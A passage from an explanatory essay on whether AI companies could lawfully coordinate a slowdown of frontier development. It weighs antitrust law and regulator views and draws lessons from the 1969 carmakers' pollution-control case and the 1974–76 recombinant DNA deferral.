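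FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Companies can't request an individual antitrust exemption from the European Union, which stopped granting them in 2004.

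Most experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for coordinated slowing but welcomed guidance from regulators. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

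Guidance would probably be enough for shared safety tests. It would help less with an agreement to limit speed, because a regulator's promise not to sue does not stop customers from suing. Only Congress could remove that risk, either by granting an exemption or by setting the limit itself, in which case each company would be obeying the law.

### The carmakers' agreement

In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to develop pollution controls jointly and share the patents for free, which they said would clean the air sooner. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold the technology back. According to the complaint, they had agreed not to seek a competitive advantage from pollution controls and had coordinated when to install them. They could allegedly have installed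 one device, a valve that sends escaping engine gases back to be burned, in cars nationwide a year earlier than they did.

The companies settled the case before trial in the autumn of 1969, without admitting guilt. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls or exchange confidential information about them, and to give anyone a free license to the patents they had shared.

Without a trial, nobody established how much delay the agreement had caused. The best clue comes from California, where the carmakers told the state in 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers. That approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers met the deadline with their own systems. Companies can apparently slow a technology together for years, but only while no outsider offers it, and in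 frontier AI that outsider could be a Chinese developer.

The carmakers were accused of delaying a remedy, whereas AI companies that slowed down together would be delaying the source of the danger. The case is therefore more relevant as a warning about joint safety standards than about a joint slowdown, because rivals that agree on one standard have little reason to exceed it.

### The biologists who waited

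In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The bacterium they used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

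In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched each experiment's risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

The deferral therefore lasted about seven months for most of the experiments it covered, and formal rules followed 23 months after the letter. Some work with animal viruses waited until the NIH relaxed its rules in 1979. No one is known to have breached the 1974 deferral, in the United States or abroad. But it did not slow the whole field, because researchers could continue other DNA experiments.

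Complying was easy partly because few laboratories had mastered the technique and their leaders knew one another. Most of the laboratories also depended on public grants, which funders could withdraw. A biologist had little to gain from a secret experiment, because the reward came from publishing the discovery, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company, however, can profit from a secret advance by using it to build its next model. It also answers to investors, and Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus included a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

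Biologists' restraint came under strain once they too were competing to make a commercial product. By 1977 several teams were racing to make insulin in bacteria. One, at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA. In 1978 a Harvard team took its experiments to a British military laboratory because it could not easily get the containment that American rules required at home. Genentech and its partners won the race that year with synthetic DNA, which was less restricted than natural human genes. If Genentech had broken the rules, the NIH could not have cut off its funding, because the company's money came from investors.
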